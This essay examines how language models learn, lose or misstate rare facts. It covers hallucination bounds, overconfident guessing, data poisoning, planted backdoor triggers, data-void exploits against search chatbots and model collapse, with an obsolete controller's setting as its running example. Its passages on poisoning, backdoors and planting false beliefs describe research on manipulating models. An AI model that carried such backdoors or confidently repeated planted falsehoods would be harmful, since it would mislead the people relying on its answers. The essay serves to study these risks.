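- The model is roughly calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often things occur in the training distribution. Pretraining encourages this, because a simple rescaling of badly calibrated probabilities would lower the penalty.

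Let N be the number of training examples, s the share of them that concern a question appearing exactly once, E the smallest number of wrong answers available for any question, and δ the degree of miscalibration. Then, with at least 99% probability,

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Suppose a corpus contains 100 million birthday statements, and 20 million of them concern people who appear only once, so s is 0.20. Each person has 364 wrong dates, so 2/E is about 0.005, and the third term is about 0.015. A well-calibrated model will then answer at least 18% of birthday questions wrongly.

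The errors in the proof come from facts that the model never saw, and the single mentions only help to estimate how many of those there are. The proof therefore doesn't imply that models cannot learn a fact from a single mention. Kalai and colleagues describe an algorithm with an error rate close to the limit, which requires it to remember nearly everything it has seen once. Judging by the document counts and the mixing experiments, actual models seem to do much worse on rare facts, so weak learning is an additional source of error.

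The formula implies nothing about the controller alone. With N equal to 40, the third term is about 9, so the lower limit is far below zero. Even with a million examples, the term is about 0.12. The argument could apply to a very broad class, such as the settings of all industrial equipment. But many settings have only a few plausible values, and related products often share them, so the facts are not entirely arbitrary. The 2023 version has the opposite weakness. *Innovation* (2026) points out that one form of it no longer rules anything out once the corpus is large enough relative to the number of possible statements that never appeared.

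Contamination violates the assumption that the training text is true. Kalai and colleagues expect errors in the text to raise the model's error rate further, but they do not calculate by how much. Contamination could also make the count of single mentions misleading. If a generated page repeats a setting that had appeared only once, that setting no longer counts as a single mention, even though nobody has checked it again.

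Developers can avoid the limit by making a model decline when it is unsure. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a program that looks up answers in a fixed database and otherwise replies "I don't know". This program never states a falsehood, but it is not calibrated in the sense the proof requires. The limit applies to models straight after pretraining, and later training can teach them to abstain.

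### Memorization, recall and reasoning

A model can retain a fact in a form that is of little use. Suppose the controller's manual states the loss-of-contact setting in one sentence. A model that can complete the sentence from its opening words has memorized it verbatim. But a technician would more likely ask how long a valve will stay open if the network cable comes loose, and to answer, the model must recall the fact from a question worded differently. To decide whether it is safe to unplug the cable for two minutes, the model must reason from the fact and from knowledge about the valve and the rest of the plant.

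Most of the experiments above measure recall. Kandpal and colleagues asked quiz questions rather than testing whether models could continue a passage. Allen-Zhu and Li note that models can use the knowledge they measured to answer questions, not just repeat it word for word. But their main experiments phrased each fact in many different ways. If two of the three documents about the controller copied the manual, the three might use nearly identical wording, and the same number of exposures could teach the model less.

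*CoLoTa* (Toroghi, Guo and Sanner, 2025) tests reasoning with questions from two existing tests, replacing the famous people and places in them with obscure ones from Wikidata. One original question was whether Barack Obama and François Mitterrand could have met while both were president. The new version asks whether Liau Hiok-hian and Virginia Raggi could have met while both were council members. The reasoning is much the same, but a model is far less likely to know the dates.

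OpenAI's o1, the strongest of the five models tested, fell from 88% to 67% accuracy on questions and from 93% to 71% on claims when the facts were obscure. Every answer is true or false, so random guessing would score about 50% if the two were equally common. o1 still answered 97% of the obscure questions and 99% of the obscure claims. Llama-3.3-70B declined more often, answering 70% and 71% respectively.

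o1's reasoning also got worse on the obscure questions. Toroghi and colleagues checked whether each step in its answers followed from the previous ones. This was true of every answer they checked on the original questions, but of 83% on the obscure ones. Part of the decline may have come from the researchers making some questions more indirect, and so harder, when rewriting them. But unfamiliar facts could plausibly interfere with reasoning too. If so, a model could give bad advice about a controller even when it has the right value.

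These models date from 2024 or earlier. More recent work has raised the same concern about professional subjects, but without measuring how often each fact appeared in training. The survey by Badhe and colleagues cites a study of rare diseases in which openly available models missed about 60% of the diagnoses, even though the prompt included the relevant symptoms. So giving a model the facts of a case may not be enough if it has learned little about the condition.

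### How often models guess

Models differ greatly in what they do when they lack an answer. AA-Omniscience measures this with its hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly. Artificial Analysis (2026), which runs the test, reported a rate of 51% for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with no loss of accuracy.

In the November 2025 results from Jackson and colleagues, Grok 4 and GPT-5 were equally accurate, but Grok 4 gave wrong answers to 64% of the questions it could not answer correctly, and GPT-5 to 81%. Claude 4.5 Haiku's rate was only 26%. Across the two sets of results, the rate ranged from 26% to 92%.

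Developers' incentives may explain some of this. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten widely used tests in 2025 and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know", so guessing could only raise a model's score. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* now includes the hallucination rate in the company's overall index, but at half the weight of accuracy (5% against 10%).

The difference between 26% and 92% would matter a great deal in a thinly documented field, where a model will fail on most questions. Suppose two models each fail on 90 out of 100 questions about obscure controller settings. The model with the 92% rate would give a technician about 83 wrong values, and the one with the 26% rate would give about 23. The second model is much safer to use, although both answer the same number of questions correctly.

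Those rates may not hold for obscure settings. Jackson and colleagues had a language model write the questions from authoritative academic and industry sources, and facts in such sources can also be common on the web. The test does not record how many training documents support each answer. A model might decline to answer more often about a controller that rarely appears in its training data, or it might give a value that belongs to a more familiar one.

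A model's guesses about a fact it has not learned also tend to vary, so asking more than once can expose them. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. A technician who asked about the controller three times and got three different values would have good reason to look for the manual. If the model had instead learned one wrong value from many generated pages, it might give that value every time, and the repetition would make the mistake more convincing.

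## How false text competes with true text in training and in search

Generated pages about the controller do harm if they lead a model to give a technician a false value for the loss-of-contact setting instead of the value in the manual. A model can learn the false value in training or read it in a search result. A single false page in the search results may be enough to mislead the model. In training, the outcome could depend on how many false documents there are, what share of the text about the setting they make up, or how consistently they give the same value.

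### Training on contradictory answers

Mathematics is convenient for testing the effect of consistency because software can produce any number of right and wrong answers. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small models from scratch on 5,000 worked problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one version of the corpus, the wrong solutions contained random errors, while in another, all the wrong solutions to a given type of problem followed the same false rule.

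Krestnikov then compared the probability that a model gave to the correct solution with the total for that solution and every wrong one the software could have produced:

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + sum of P(wrong))

A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its training text would score 50%. A model with 86 million parameters scored 59.0% when the errors were random and 48.8% when they followed a consistent false rule. The second score was slightly below 50% because the false solutions were slightly shorter. Models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters showed the same contrast, scoring about 55% to 57% with random errors and 49% to 51% with the consistent rule.

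Training therefore gave correct solutions a slight advantage over scattered errors and usually none over errors that agreed. The one exception was a false rule that altered only the first multiplication in each problem. The 86-million-parameter model gave correct solutions a 55.6% share against this rule, and Krestnikov has no tested explanation. Errors could also cancel the advantage without following a single rule. The correct share in a 474-million-parameter model fell to 43.4% when the wrong answer varied from problem to problem in a pattern the model could learn.

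Scattered errors are also weaker because they split the probability among themselves. In one experiment, each problem had one correct solution and four random wrong ones. The correct solution received 36.1% of the probability, leaving an average of about 16% for each wrong one. A user usually sees only one answer, and the correct one can be the most likely even when most of the training text is wrong.

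Consistent errors don't split in this way, and their effect depended heavily on how common they were. When the false rule supplied 60% of the solutions, the model ranked the false solution higher in 72% of pairs. At 80%, it did so in 90% of pairs.

In the controller example, the setting has three genuine mentions, and generated pages add four more each year. Generated mentions would make up about 57% of the total after one year and 80% after three. If they all gave the value from newer controllers, these proportions would be close to those at which Krestnikov's models mostly preferred the false rule.

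The comparison with mathematics is imperfect, because correct solutions to different problems follow the same rules, which a model can partly work out. A model can't work out an arbitrary controller setting from a rule, so truth may not have even a slight advantage over random errors there. The result for consistent errors seems more likely to carry over. Krestnikov also trained models on Wikipedia paragraphs, half of them with names swapped consistently, such as "Japan" for every "France" and "Tokyo" for every "Paris". The models preferred the true paragraph in only 46% to 49% of pairs.

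### The number of false documents and their share

Two studies of deliberate poisoning appear to disagree about whether the number of poisoned documents or their share of the training data matters. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that about 250 planted documents could compromise models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text did not protect them. Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, reported their result as a share. Replacing 0.001% of the training tokens with medical misinformation made models more likely to repeat medical errors, although their scores on standard medical tests did not fall.

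In a corpus the size of the one Ettinger and colleagues built, even 0.001% would be about 39,000 documents of average length. Accidental errors about one obscure product would never be that numerous, so the result is more relevant to a whole field, such as medicine. According to TechSpot, the medical models also produced more harmful answers on subjects the planted text had not covered. If accidental errors have the same effect, contamination of one product's documentation could affect answers about similar products.

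The figure of 250 documents is also a poor guide to the controller. Souly and colleagues planted a trigger, a string of text that makes the model misbehave whenever it appears in a prompt. The rest of the training text doesn't contain the trigger, so the planted documents have no true ones to compete with, whereas a false value for the controller's setting has to compete with the manual. A trigger is also meant to stay hidden during ordinary use, but an accidental falsehood appears in answers to ordinary questions, where someone who knows the subject might notice it.

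The constant number may still be compatible with the finding by Gu and colleagues that a model learns a fact only if the fact makes up a large enough share of the training text. Souly and colleagues increased the amount of text in proportion to the size of the model, so for a model ten times as large, the planted documents were ten times as rare. By the formula from Gu and colleagues, that larger model can learn facts about 14 times as rare, so the share it needed would have fallen slightly faster than the share of planted text. The same should be true of genuine documents, so larger models would get better at learning from both the manual and the generated pages.

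*Believe It or Not* (2025) comes closer to the case of an accidental false belief. It describes training models on generated documents that presented a false fact as true. The models typically began to treat the fact as true after 2,000 to 10,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, and less plausible facts needed more. At twenty pages a year, 2,000 pages about the controller would take a century to accumulate. That is somewhat reassuring, but the threshold is probably lower for the controller, because a model has little to unlearn about an obscure setting and the false value is very plausible, since most newer controllers use it.

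How much existing knowledge protects a model is less clear. In one experiment, *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on falsified facts, such as Paris being the capital of Germany. Of the facts the model had known beforehand, it afterwards gave only the correct answer for 12.2%, only the false one for 29.1%, both for 37.2% and neither for 21.4%. Of the facts it had not known, it gave the false answer for 55.6%. Knowing a fact therefore did not stop the model from learning the false version, but it still gave the true answer for about half of the facts it had known. The test was harsh because the false statements came last in training, with no true ones alongside them.

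### Rival accounts in real web text

Evidence from large models trained on ordinary web text is harder to interpret, because few developers publish their corpora. In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,094 questions that web pages answer differently, with each answer supported by an authoritative source. One is when Mother Teresa was born, which some pages give as 26 August 1910 and others as 27 August. The researchers took the disagreements from pages that a standard quality filter would discard, to find facts that models had probably seen only rarely.

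Thirty-two models answered the questions without looking anything up. The best, Kimi K3, gave both accounts on 52.4% of the questions and only one on nearly all the others. It failed completely on 2.4%. Larger models did better, but models of every size often gave only one account.

Pan and colleagues then counted the documents supporting each account in a public corpus. When the more common account had one standard deviation more documents, the share of questions that models failed completely was about 10 percentage points lower, but the share on which they gave only one account was about 14 points higher. When the less common account had more documents, the share on which models gave both accounts was about 15 points higher. These are only associations, and the counts may not match any given model's training data.

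If the pattern is causal, adding genuine documents in sparse domains could help a model retain the true value even if generated pages still outnumber them. But models did worst on consumer products and services, the category that most resembles the controller. They gave both accounts on an average of 6.2% of questions in that category, compared with 38.7% for people, organisations and events. Even when a model gives both values, a technician would need to know which one came from the manual.

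When sources conflict, models can learn to favor the more reliable one. *Taken out of context* (2023) describes an experiment in which the training text included conflicting descriptions of chatbots from two news sources. Other passages, which named no source, agreed with one of the two more often. After training, the models gave that source's answers in every condition.

A model might therefore learn from well-documented products that one parts dealer's pages are often wrong, and so give less weight to that dealer's page about the controller. This would work only if the training text included source labels and the model applied what it learned about one product to another. The dealer's generated pages about popular products would also have to be wrong fairly often. If they were accurate and only the pages about obscure products were wrong, the model would learn to treat them all as reliable.

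### The spread of "vegetative electron microscopy"

"Vegetative electron microscopy" is a meaningless phrase that sounds like the name of a laboratory technique. Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, trace it to two 1950s papers in the journal Bacteriological Reviews. The software used to digitise them joined words from neighbouring columns. Retraction Watch, a site that reports on withdrawn papers, describes a 1959 article in which "vegetative" appears in the left column opposite "electron microscopy" in the right.

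The phrase then appeared in the English captions and abstracts of two Iranian papers from 2017 and 2019. By April 2025 it was in 22 papers on Google Scholar. Springer Nature retracted one of them in 2024 after an investigation found several problems with it. Elsevier at first defended the phrase in another paper as short for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures", but later issued a correction.

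Snoswell and colleagues tested whether models had learned the phrase by giving them snippets of the original papers to complete. GPT-3 consistently produced "vegetative electron microscopy", while the earlier models GPT-2 and BERT did not. The error persisted in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5.

The faulty scan, the published papers and the models' completions are all well documented, but the connections between them are largely conjecture. Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who investigates scientific fraud, suggested that an AI model picked up the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" from the 1959 scan and that it was then copied into fraudulent papers. The 2017 paper came out before GPT-3 existed, so GPT-3 cannot have started the chain. The phrase may also be a translation error, because the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot. If so, the Iranian papers may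 have had nothing to do with the scan.

How the phrase got into the models is also uncertain. Snoswell and colleagues call Common Crawl the "most likely" route, based on what is publicly known about each model's training data. But GPT-3 was also far larger than GPT-2 and BERT, and larger models learn rarer facts, so comparing these models doesn't isolate the effect of the data. No one seems to know whether the phrase got into the later papers from a chatbot, a translation program or other papers.

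The case makes it plausible that a rare error can get into a model even though the correct term, "scanning electron microscopy", is far more common. But completing a snippet from a paper tests verbatim memory, and doesn't show that the models would have recommended the technique to someone who asked how to examine a sample. The error also began with people and scanning software, so the case is at most an analogy for contamination by generated text.

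### The bixonimania experiment

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented a disease called bixonimania to see whether chatbots would repeat it. Its symptoms included sore eyes and discoloured eyelids, and its supposed cause was blue light from computer screens. In early 2024 her team published two posts on the blogging site Medium and two reports on a preprint server, which hosts papers that have not been peer reviewed. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* describes the experiment, drawing on a report by Chris Stokel-Walker in Nature.

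The papers contained many signs that they were fake. The lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, translates as "lying loser". The acknowledgements mentioned funding from the Galactic Triad and colleagues at the Starship Enterprise. At least one paper included the sentence "This entire paper is made up."

Chatbots were nevertheless repeating the claims in April 2024. Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", Google's Gemini attributed it to excessive exposure to blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might match. Some of these answers came after questions that named the disease, but others came after users asked about blue light and discoloured eyelids without naming it.

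Legal Insurrection's *Bixonimania* (2026) reports that three researchers at an Indian medical institute cited the preprints about the disease as genuine in Cureus, a peer-reviewed Springer Nature journal. Cureus retracted the paper in March 2026. The newsletter aicentral reports that the retraction followed an inquiry from Nature, and that Osmanovic Thunström blames researchers who use AI tools to compile references without checking them. That suspicion is reasonable, but people were citing papers without reading them long before chatbots existed.

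Osmanovic Thunström had the idea while teaching students where models get their training data, but the result came so quickly that retrieval is a more likely explanation than training. Developers usually take months to collect text, train a model and test it, so a chatbot that repeats a claim within weeks of its publication most likely found it through a web search. Asking the same questions with the search tool turned off could have tested this.

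Bixonimania, the invented disease, is also no longer a good test, because it now has its own Wikipedia page and wide press coverage. A chatbot that searches for it today should find many accurate pages about the hoax. A wrong setting for an old controller is unlikely to get this kind of attention.

### When a search finds only false pages

Retrieval can help with rare facts, as Kandpal and colleagues found, because a model can read the answer from a single page. But it can repeat a false value from a single page just as easily. Implanting a false fact through training took thousands of documents, whereas with retrieval one bad page is enough if the search returns no good ones.

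Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, created 56 data voids in five subject areas, published one misleading page for each, and put related questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro. The page's content or a link to it appeared in 31% of the responses, and in 42.3% when the page was on one of the more visible sites. Only 26.8% of the responses that used or cited the content included a warning. Asking in a sceptical tone helped slightly, and the choice of chatbot made no large difference.

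At a 31% success rate, most responses did not contain the planted material, which is somewhat reassuring. The researchers also chose subjects and wording to suit their purpose, whereas most generated pages about old equipment are only meant to fill out a catalogue. But the researchers planted only one page per subject, and a technician would find far more than that if generated pages about the controller kept accumulating for years.

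The genuine pages may be online too, but a search may not return them. Suppose that three genuine pages and twelve generated ones mention the setting, as they would after about three years, and that a search returns five of the fifteen at random. The five would include no genuine pages about 26% of the time, exactly one about 49% of the time, and a majority of genuine pages only about 2% of the time.

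A model that finds one genuine page among several false ones may not follow it. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 openly available models two conflicting tables about an invented person, place or product, and attributed each table to an invented source. The models generally preferred government agencies to newspapers, and newspapers to individuals and social media users. But when the social media user's table appeared twice, every model preferred it to the government's.

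This happened even when both copies came from the same user. When Schuster and colleagues instead named two users above a single copy of the table, the models still favoured the government. The repeated text evidently mattered more than the number of people behind it. If the same is true of web pages, two generated pages with the same wrong value could outweigh the manual, even if the model can identify the manual.

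The models in the experiment chose between two answers without reasoning first, and newer models that reason at length might do better. Removing near-copies from search results would also help, although it could miss generated pages that word the same error differently.

A plausible error may be especially hard to reject. *MillStone* (2025) summarises earlier work by Su and colleagues on 533,000 pairs of claims and evidence. They found that models readily accept evidence supplied with a question and prefer evidence consistent with what they learned in training. Conflicts that seemed reasonable confused the models more than explicit factual errors did. The false value for the controller is the one that newer controllers use, so it may well seem more reasonable than the true one.

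### Whether rankings favour generated text

The ranking method strongly affects which texts appear in search results. *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025) describes several studies in which neural retrievers, which compare meanings, ranked generated text above human text with the same meaning. Older methods that match words showed no consistent preference.

Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, tested how search rankings change as generated pages accumulate. For each of 1,000 questions, they collected ten web pages from Google and added up to 20 generated articles that combined information from those pages. When 67% of the pages were generated, generated pages filled about 80% of the top ten search results, both with word matching and with a ranker that used a language model.

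The accuracy of the answers barely changed, going from 68.2% to 67.7% with word matching and from 68.4% to 70.2% with the language-model ranker. The generated articles were correct more often than the original pages (66.8% against 51.7%), probably because each combined several sources. So a ranking that favours generated text is not necessarily harmful if the text comes from good documents. But the generated pages in the controller example do not draw on the manual.

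Yu and colleagues also tested generated pages with deliberately wrong names and numbers. At the same 67% contamination, these pages took about 19% of the top ten places when search used word matching, and accuracy fell from 68.2% to 65.6%. With the language-model ranker, they took less than 0.1% of the places.

This is the best evidence that better search could solve the problem, but it may not extend to thinly documented fields. Every question had ten original pages, enough to fill all ten places without any generated ones. If only three genuine pages mention the controller's setting, seven places must go to something else or stay empty. The questions were also fairly ordinary, so the language model might have detected some errors using what it learned in training, which would not help with the controller.

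Commercial search engines also use other signals, such as how many sites link to a page. Graphite suspects that these signals may lower the ranking of generated text. Consistent with this, Allaham and Diakopoulos found that generated pages made up a fairly low share of AI search engines' citations, although the subjects they covered have plenty of human writing. The same signals could also lower the manual's ranking if the only copy is a scan on a retired engineer's personal site that hardly anyone links to.

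### Replies to the concern

People were deceiving one another online long before language models, and some of the cases above began with people. Social scientists Goodman and Rashid, quoted in Smithsonian magazine, write that "Misinformation has always existed". A viral thread about bixonimania falsely claimed that ChatGPT had diagnosed 40 million people with the disease. According to aicentral, that figure is OpenAI's estimate of daily questions on any health topic.

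This reply is right that a search engine can return a false page whoever wrote it. But people tend to write hoaxes about subjects they find interesting or profitable. Few would bother to invent settings for thousands of discontinued industrial products, whereas a parts dealer can generate pages for all of them with a language model, without intending to deceive anyone. Errors in generated pages are also more likely to agree if the pages come from a few similar models.

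Better models may check sources more carefully. Schuster and colleagues trained a small model to give consistent answers whether or not a table appeared twice, and told it to consider the credibility of its sources. This reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79.2% while keeping most of the model's original preferences among sources. Alber and colleagues checked medical answers against a structured database of medical knowledge and caught 91.9% of the harmful content. Such a database probably does not exist for an old controller, and compiling one would require the manuals that are hard to find.

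Checking sources also works only if there is a good source to find. A chatbot can rank a manufacturer above a parts dealer, but that doesn't supply the right value if the manual is not online. It could also mistake several generated pages for independent confirmation of one another. Results published by Guerra and colleagues in October 2026 indicate that widely used chatbots still often fail to warn users when the evidence is thin.

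The models could not determine which table was right, so the safest response was to decline. Schuster and colleagues repeated their test with "Can't be answered" as a third option. When the tables had no sources attached, nine of the 13 models gave that option a probability of 20% or less. Adding the sources made little difference for most of them. But some models chose "Can't be answered" much more often than others, so developers can probably change the tendency to guess.

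If the chatbot declined to answer, the technician would still not have the right value. The chatbot could help more by saying that it found only dealers' pages and no manual, and by giving the manual's title or document number if it can find either. The technician could then ask the manufacturer or a colleague for a copy.

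## What model collapse means and how fast rare material disappears

Later models may train on the generated pages about the controller and then write more. Model collapse is the damage that can build up over such rounds. Whether rare material disappears depends largely on what happens to the human-written text between rounds.

### Early and late collapse

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024), which builds on a 2023 preprint, distinguishes two stages of model collapse. In early collapse, a model loses information about the tails of the distribution, the things that rarely occur in the original data. In late collapse, its output bears little resemblance to the original data and usually has much less variety. Early collapse is the concern for a technician who needs an obscure setting, because a model can lose that setting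 and still write well about almost everything else.

Shumailov and colleagues identify three sources of error that can compound over the rounds:

- Statistical error arises because each round of generated text is a finite sample. If a model would state the controller's setting once in a million pages and it writes only half a million, the setting may never come up.
- Expressivity error arises when a model cannot represent the data exactly, as when someone fits a single bell curve to data with two peaks.
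- Approximation error comes from the training procedure, which may not find the best weights even with unlimited data.

Statistical error is the main cause of model collapse, and it can cause collapse without the other errors. Even if a model reproduces the frequencies in its training text perfectly, a sample of its output can miss an item. The next model, trained on that sample, gives the item a frequency of zero, and no later model can bring it back. Eventually only one item is left. The chance that a particular item is the last one equals its share of the original text.

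Collapse is as likely to remove a rare mistake as an equally rare fact, so it could even remove some scattered errors. For the controller, the correct value is more likely to disappear because the false value is more common.

To test the idea on language models, Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a Meta model with 125 million parameters, on a set of Wikipedia articles. They had it continue each 64-token block of the articles with 64 more tokens, then fine-tuned the next model on the continuations. They scored each model by its perplexity on real articles. Perplexity is e raised to the average penalty per token, so lower is better. Fine-tuning on the real articles lowered perplexity from 115 to 34.

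When Shumailov and colleagues kept none of the original articles for later rounds, performance worsened by 20 to 28 perplexity points. When they kept a random 10% in each round, the decline was minor, with plotted perplexities between roughly 32 and 42 over nine rounds. The models with retained data were also trained for ten passes over their text instead of five, so the comparison is not entirely clean. But it is early evidence that keeping a modest amount of the original text helps a lot.

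The experiment may have exaggerated the loss of rare material because it generated text with beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation, whereas chatbots usually choose their words with some randomness. The later models' text became more predictable overall, but it also included more passages that the first model would almost never have written. For example, the second model continued a prompt about medieval church towers by mentioning a St. Peter's Basilica in Buenos Aires. The experiment therefore produced new errors as well as a loss of variety, but it did not track whether particular facts survived.

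### Eight definitions

Other researchers have used "model collapse" for quite different outcomes. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, went through 28 papers and found eight definitions, which fall into three groups:

- The model's average error on real data rises. Some papers require a catastrophic rise, some count any rise, and some require the error to grow without limit over the rounds.
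- The output changes shape. Its variety shrinks toward nothing, distinct groups vanish or blend together, the tails disappear, or the model produces things that have no counterpart in the real data.
- Additional training data improves the model by a different amount than it would if all the data were real.

Whether a result counts as collapse can depend on the definition. In one experiment with an image generator, the error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse because the error had risen, but another group thought the models had avoided collapse because the error had stopped rising.

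A single paper can also mix definitions of model collapse. Shumailov and colleagues prove that if someone repeatedly fits a bell curve to samples from the previous curve, the expected distance from the original grows without limit. The tails also vanish, but Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the distance grows because the centre of the curve wanders.

For a sparse domain, the relevant definition of model collapse is the disappearance of the tails of the data distribution. Average error is nearly useless as a measure of this, because a model could lose all information about the controller's setting and its average error would barely change.

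*When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) uses a definition closer to the argument for concern. It counts a model as collapsed if its error is much larger than it would have been with the same amount of natural data. Under this definition, a model can improve on its predecessors and still count as collapsed.

### What happens to the original text

In a replacement experiment, each new model trains only on the output of the previous one. Many early papers on collapse used this design, which makes the rounds easy to compare. Schaeffer and colleagues object that the text already on the internet remains there after a model is trained. In an accumulation experiment, each round adds its generated text to the original text and the output of earlier rounds.

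*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compared the two designs using language models with 9 million to 125 million parameters. The original data was TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written, so even the "real" text was generated. In each round, the researchers trained a new model from scratch and had it write a new set of stories of the same size. The error on the original kind of story kept rising under replacement but stayed level or fell under accumulation.

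Accumulation also gives each new model more training text, which could explain the difference. The researchers checked this by enlarging the purely generated sets to the same size. The models still got worse, though more slowly, so keeping the original and older text evidently mattered.

They also proved a result for linear regression, a much simpler kind of model that fits a weighted sum to noisy data. If E is the error of the first model, then the error after n rounds is

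replacement: n × E

accumulation: (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) × E, which is always less than 1.65 × E

After ten rounds, the squared error is ten times its first-round value under replacement but only about 1.55 times that value under accumulation. Error grows more slowly under accumulation because the newest batch in round n makes up only 1/n of the data, so its noise shifts the model 1/n as much and adds only 1/n² as much to the squared error.

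The proof assumes that the noise in each round is independent, so errors in different directions partly cancel. If every generated batch pushed the model in the same direction, the shifts would add up as 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on. That sum has no upper limit, but it grows slowly, reaching about 1.9 after ten rounds and 4.2 after a hundred. Generated pages that all give the value from newer controllers are closer to this case than to independent noise.

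Average error can also hide the loss of details under accumulation. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained models to generate faces, the error under accumulation rose slowly, unlike in the language experiments. The models preserved major differences such as gender but no longer seemed to produce glasses and other accessories. An obscure setting is presumably a minor detail like the glasses, so it could be lost in the same way.

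A fixed budget, in which real and generated text compete for limited places in the training set, falls between replacement and accumulation. In *Collapse or Thrive*, Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) let both kinds of data accumulate but trained each model on a subset of constant size. They observed "slow and gradual rather than explosive degradation" in the average error.

A rare item could still be missing from the training set. Suppose the pool contains the original corpus and nine generated sets of the same size, and a developer trains on a random tenth of it. The training set then has a 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%, chance of including at least one of the three original documents that mention the setting. Developers do not sample at random, however, and their training sets have grown. Schaeffer and colleagues note that Meta trained its first Llama model on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama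 3 on 15 trillion.

Counting documents about a subject may not reveal the loss either. Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026), in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, trained image models over six rounds on a fixed number of real and generated pictures of clothing. A classifier still labeled more than a fifth of the final images as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share. The researchers had deliberately added noise to the generated data, which moved images of other items into the bag category. Still, something similar could happen in text, leaving plenty of pages about industrial controllers but very few that contain the correct settings.

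### "Strong" collapse from a small synthetic share

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) are much more pessimistic. In *Strong Model Collapse*, they find that even 1% synthetic data can lead to collapse, meaning that larger and larger training sets stop improving the model. Like Gerstgrasser and colleagues, they derive their main results for regression, so the conclusions differ mostly because of the assumptions.

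In their analysis, the synthetic data differ from the real data by a fixed gap, and the synthetic share stays constant as the total amount of data grows. With plentiful data, the extra error is approximately

extra error ≈ p² × D

where p is the synthetic share and D measures the size of the gap. A regression model trained on a mixture settles between the two sources, at a distance from the truth proportional to p. Squaring that distance gives p². Adding more data in the same proportions does not move the model any closer to the truth.

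Gerstgrasser and colleagues assume instead that generated data differ from real data only through random noise in fitting and sampling, which larger samples reduce. They also count a model as collapsed only if its error grows without limit, whereas Dohmatob and colleagues count a small permanent error as collapse. Both results can therefore be correct.

By the same formula, training data that is 1% synthetic would add only one ten-thousandth of the extra error that purely synthetic data would. *Context Collapse* (2026) summarises the finding with a threshold of 0.1%, at which the extra error would be one millionth of the purely synthetic level. The word "strong" refers to the persistence of the error rather than its size.

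For the controller's setting, the relevant share is the generated portion of the pages that mention it. With generated mentions at 57% after one year and 80% after three, the extra error is 0.33 × D and then 0.64 × D. These numbers are only a rough guide, because a regression model can output a value between those of two sources, while a language model has to output one or the other. But they illustrate how the local share of generated text can be harmful even when the global share is harmless.

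Dohmatob and colleagues also find that larger models can suffer more if the gap is large. In their simplified setting, the effect can reverse once a model has more parameters than training examples. Size alone may therefore not solve the problem, although experiments by Gu and colleagues suggest that larger models also learn rarer facts.

D depends on how people produce the text. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) reports that training on rephrased text did no harm, whereas mixtures that included textbook-style text, generated without a source document, produced patterns like those predicted by theories of collapse. The experiment covered only one round of training, but its results fit the idea that a page based on the controller's manual has a small gap, while a page based on a model's general knowledge of controllers has a large one.

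### How long a rare fact survives

None of these average errors indicates how soon a particular fact would disappear. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, calculated this for full replacement, assuming a model that reproduces the frequencies in its training text exactly. If an item appears λ times in the original text, the chance that it is still present after k rounds is approximately

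survival = 1 − exp(−λ × g_k)

where g_1 = 1 and g_(k+1) = 1 − exp(−g_k).

The formula resembles the mathematics of how surnames die out. Each mention in one round leads to a random number of mentions in the next, with an average of one. If it leads to none, its line ends. The chance that a single mention still has descendants k − 1 rounds later is g_k. The original text produces about λ mentions in the first generated set, and each has a chance g_k of having descendants in round k. The item disappears only if every line dies out, which has a probability of exp(−λ × g_k).

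For k from 1 to 5, g_k is 1, 0.632, 0.469, 0.374 and 0.312, and g_10 is 0.172. For the controller's setting, λ is 3, so its chance of surviving five rounds is 1 − exp(−3 × 0.312), or about 61%. Its chance of surviving ten rounds is about 40%.

| Mentions in the original text | After 1 round | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds | After 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 27% | 16% | 2% |
| 3 | 95% | 61% | 40% | 6% |
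| 30 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 99.4% | 44% |
| 300 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 99.7% |

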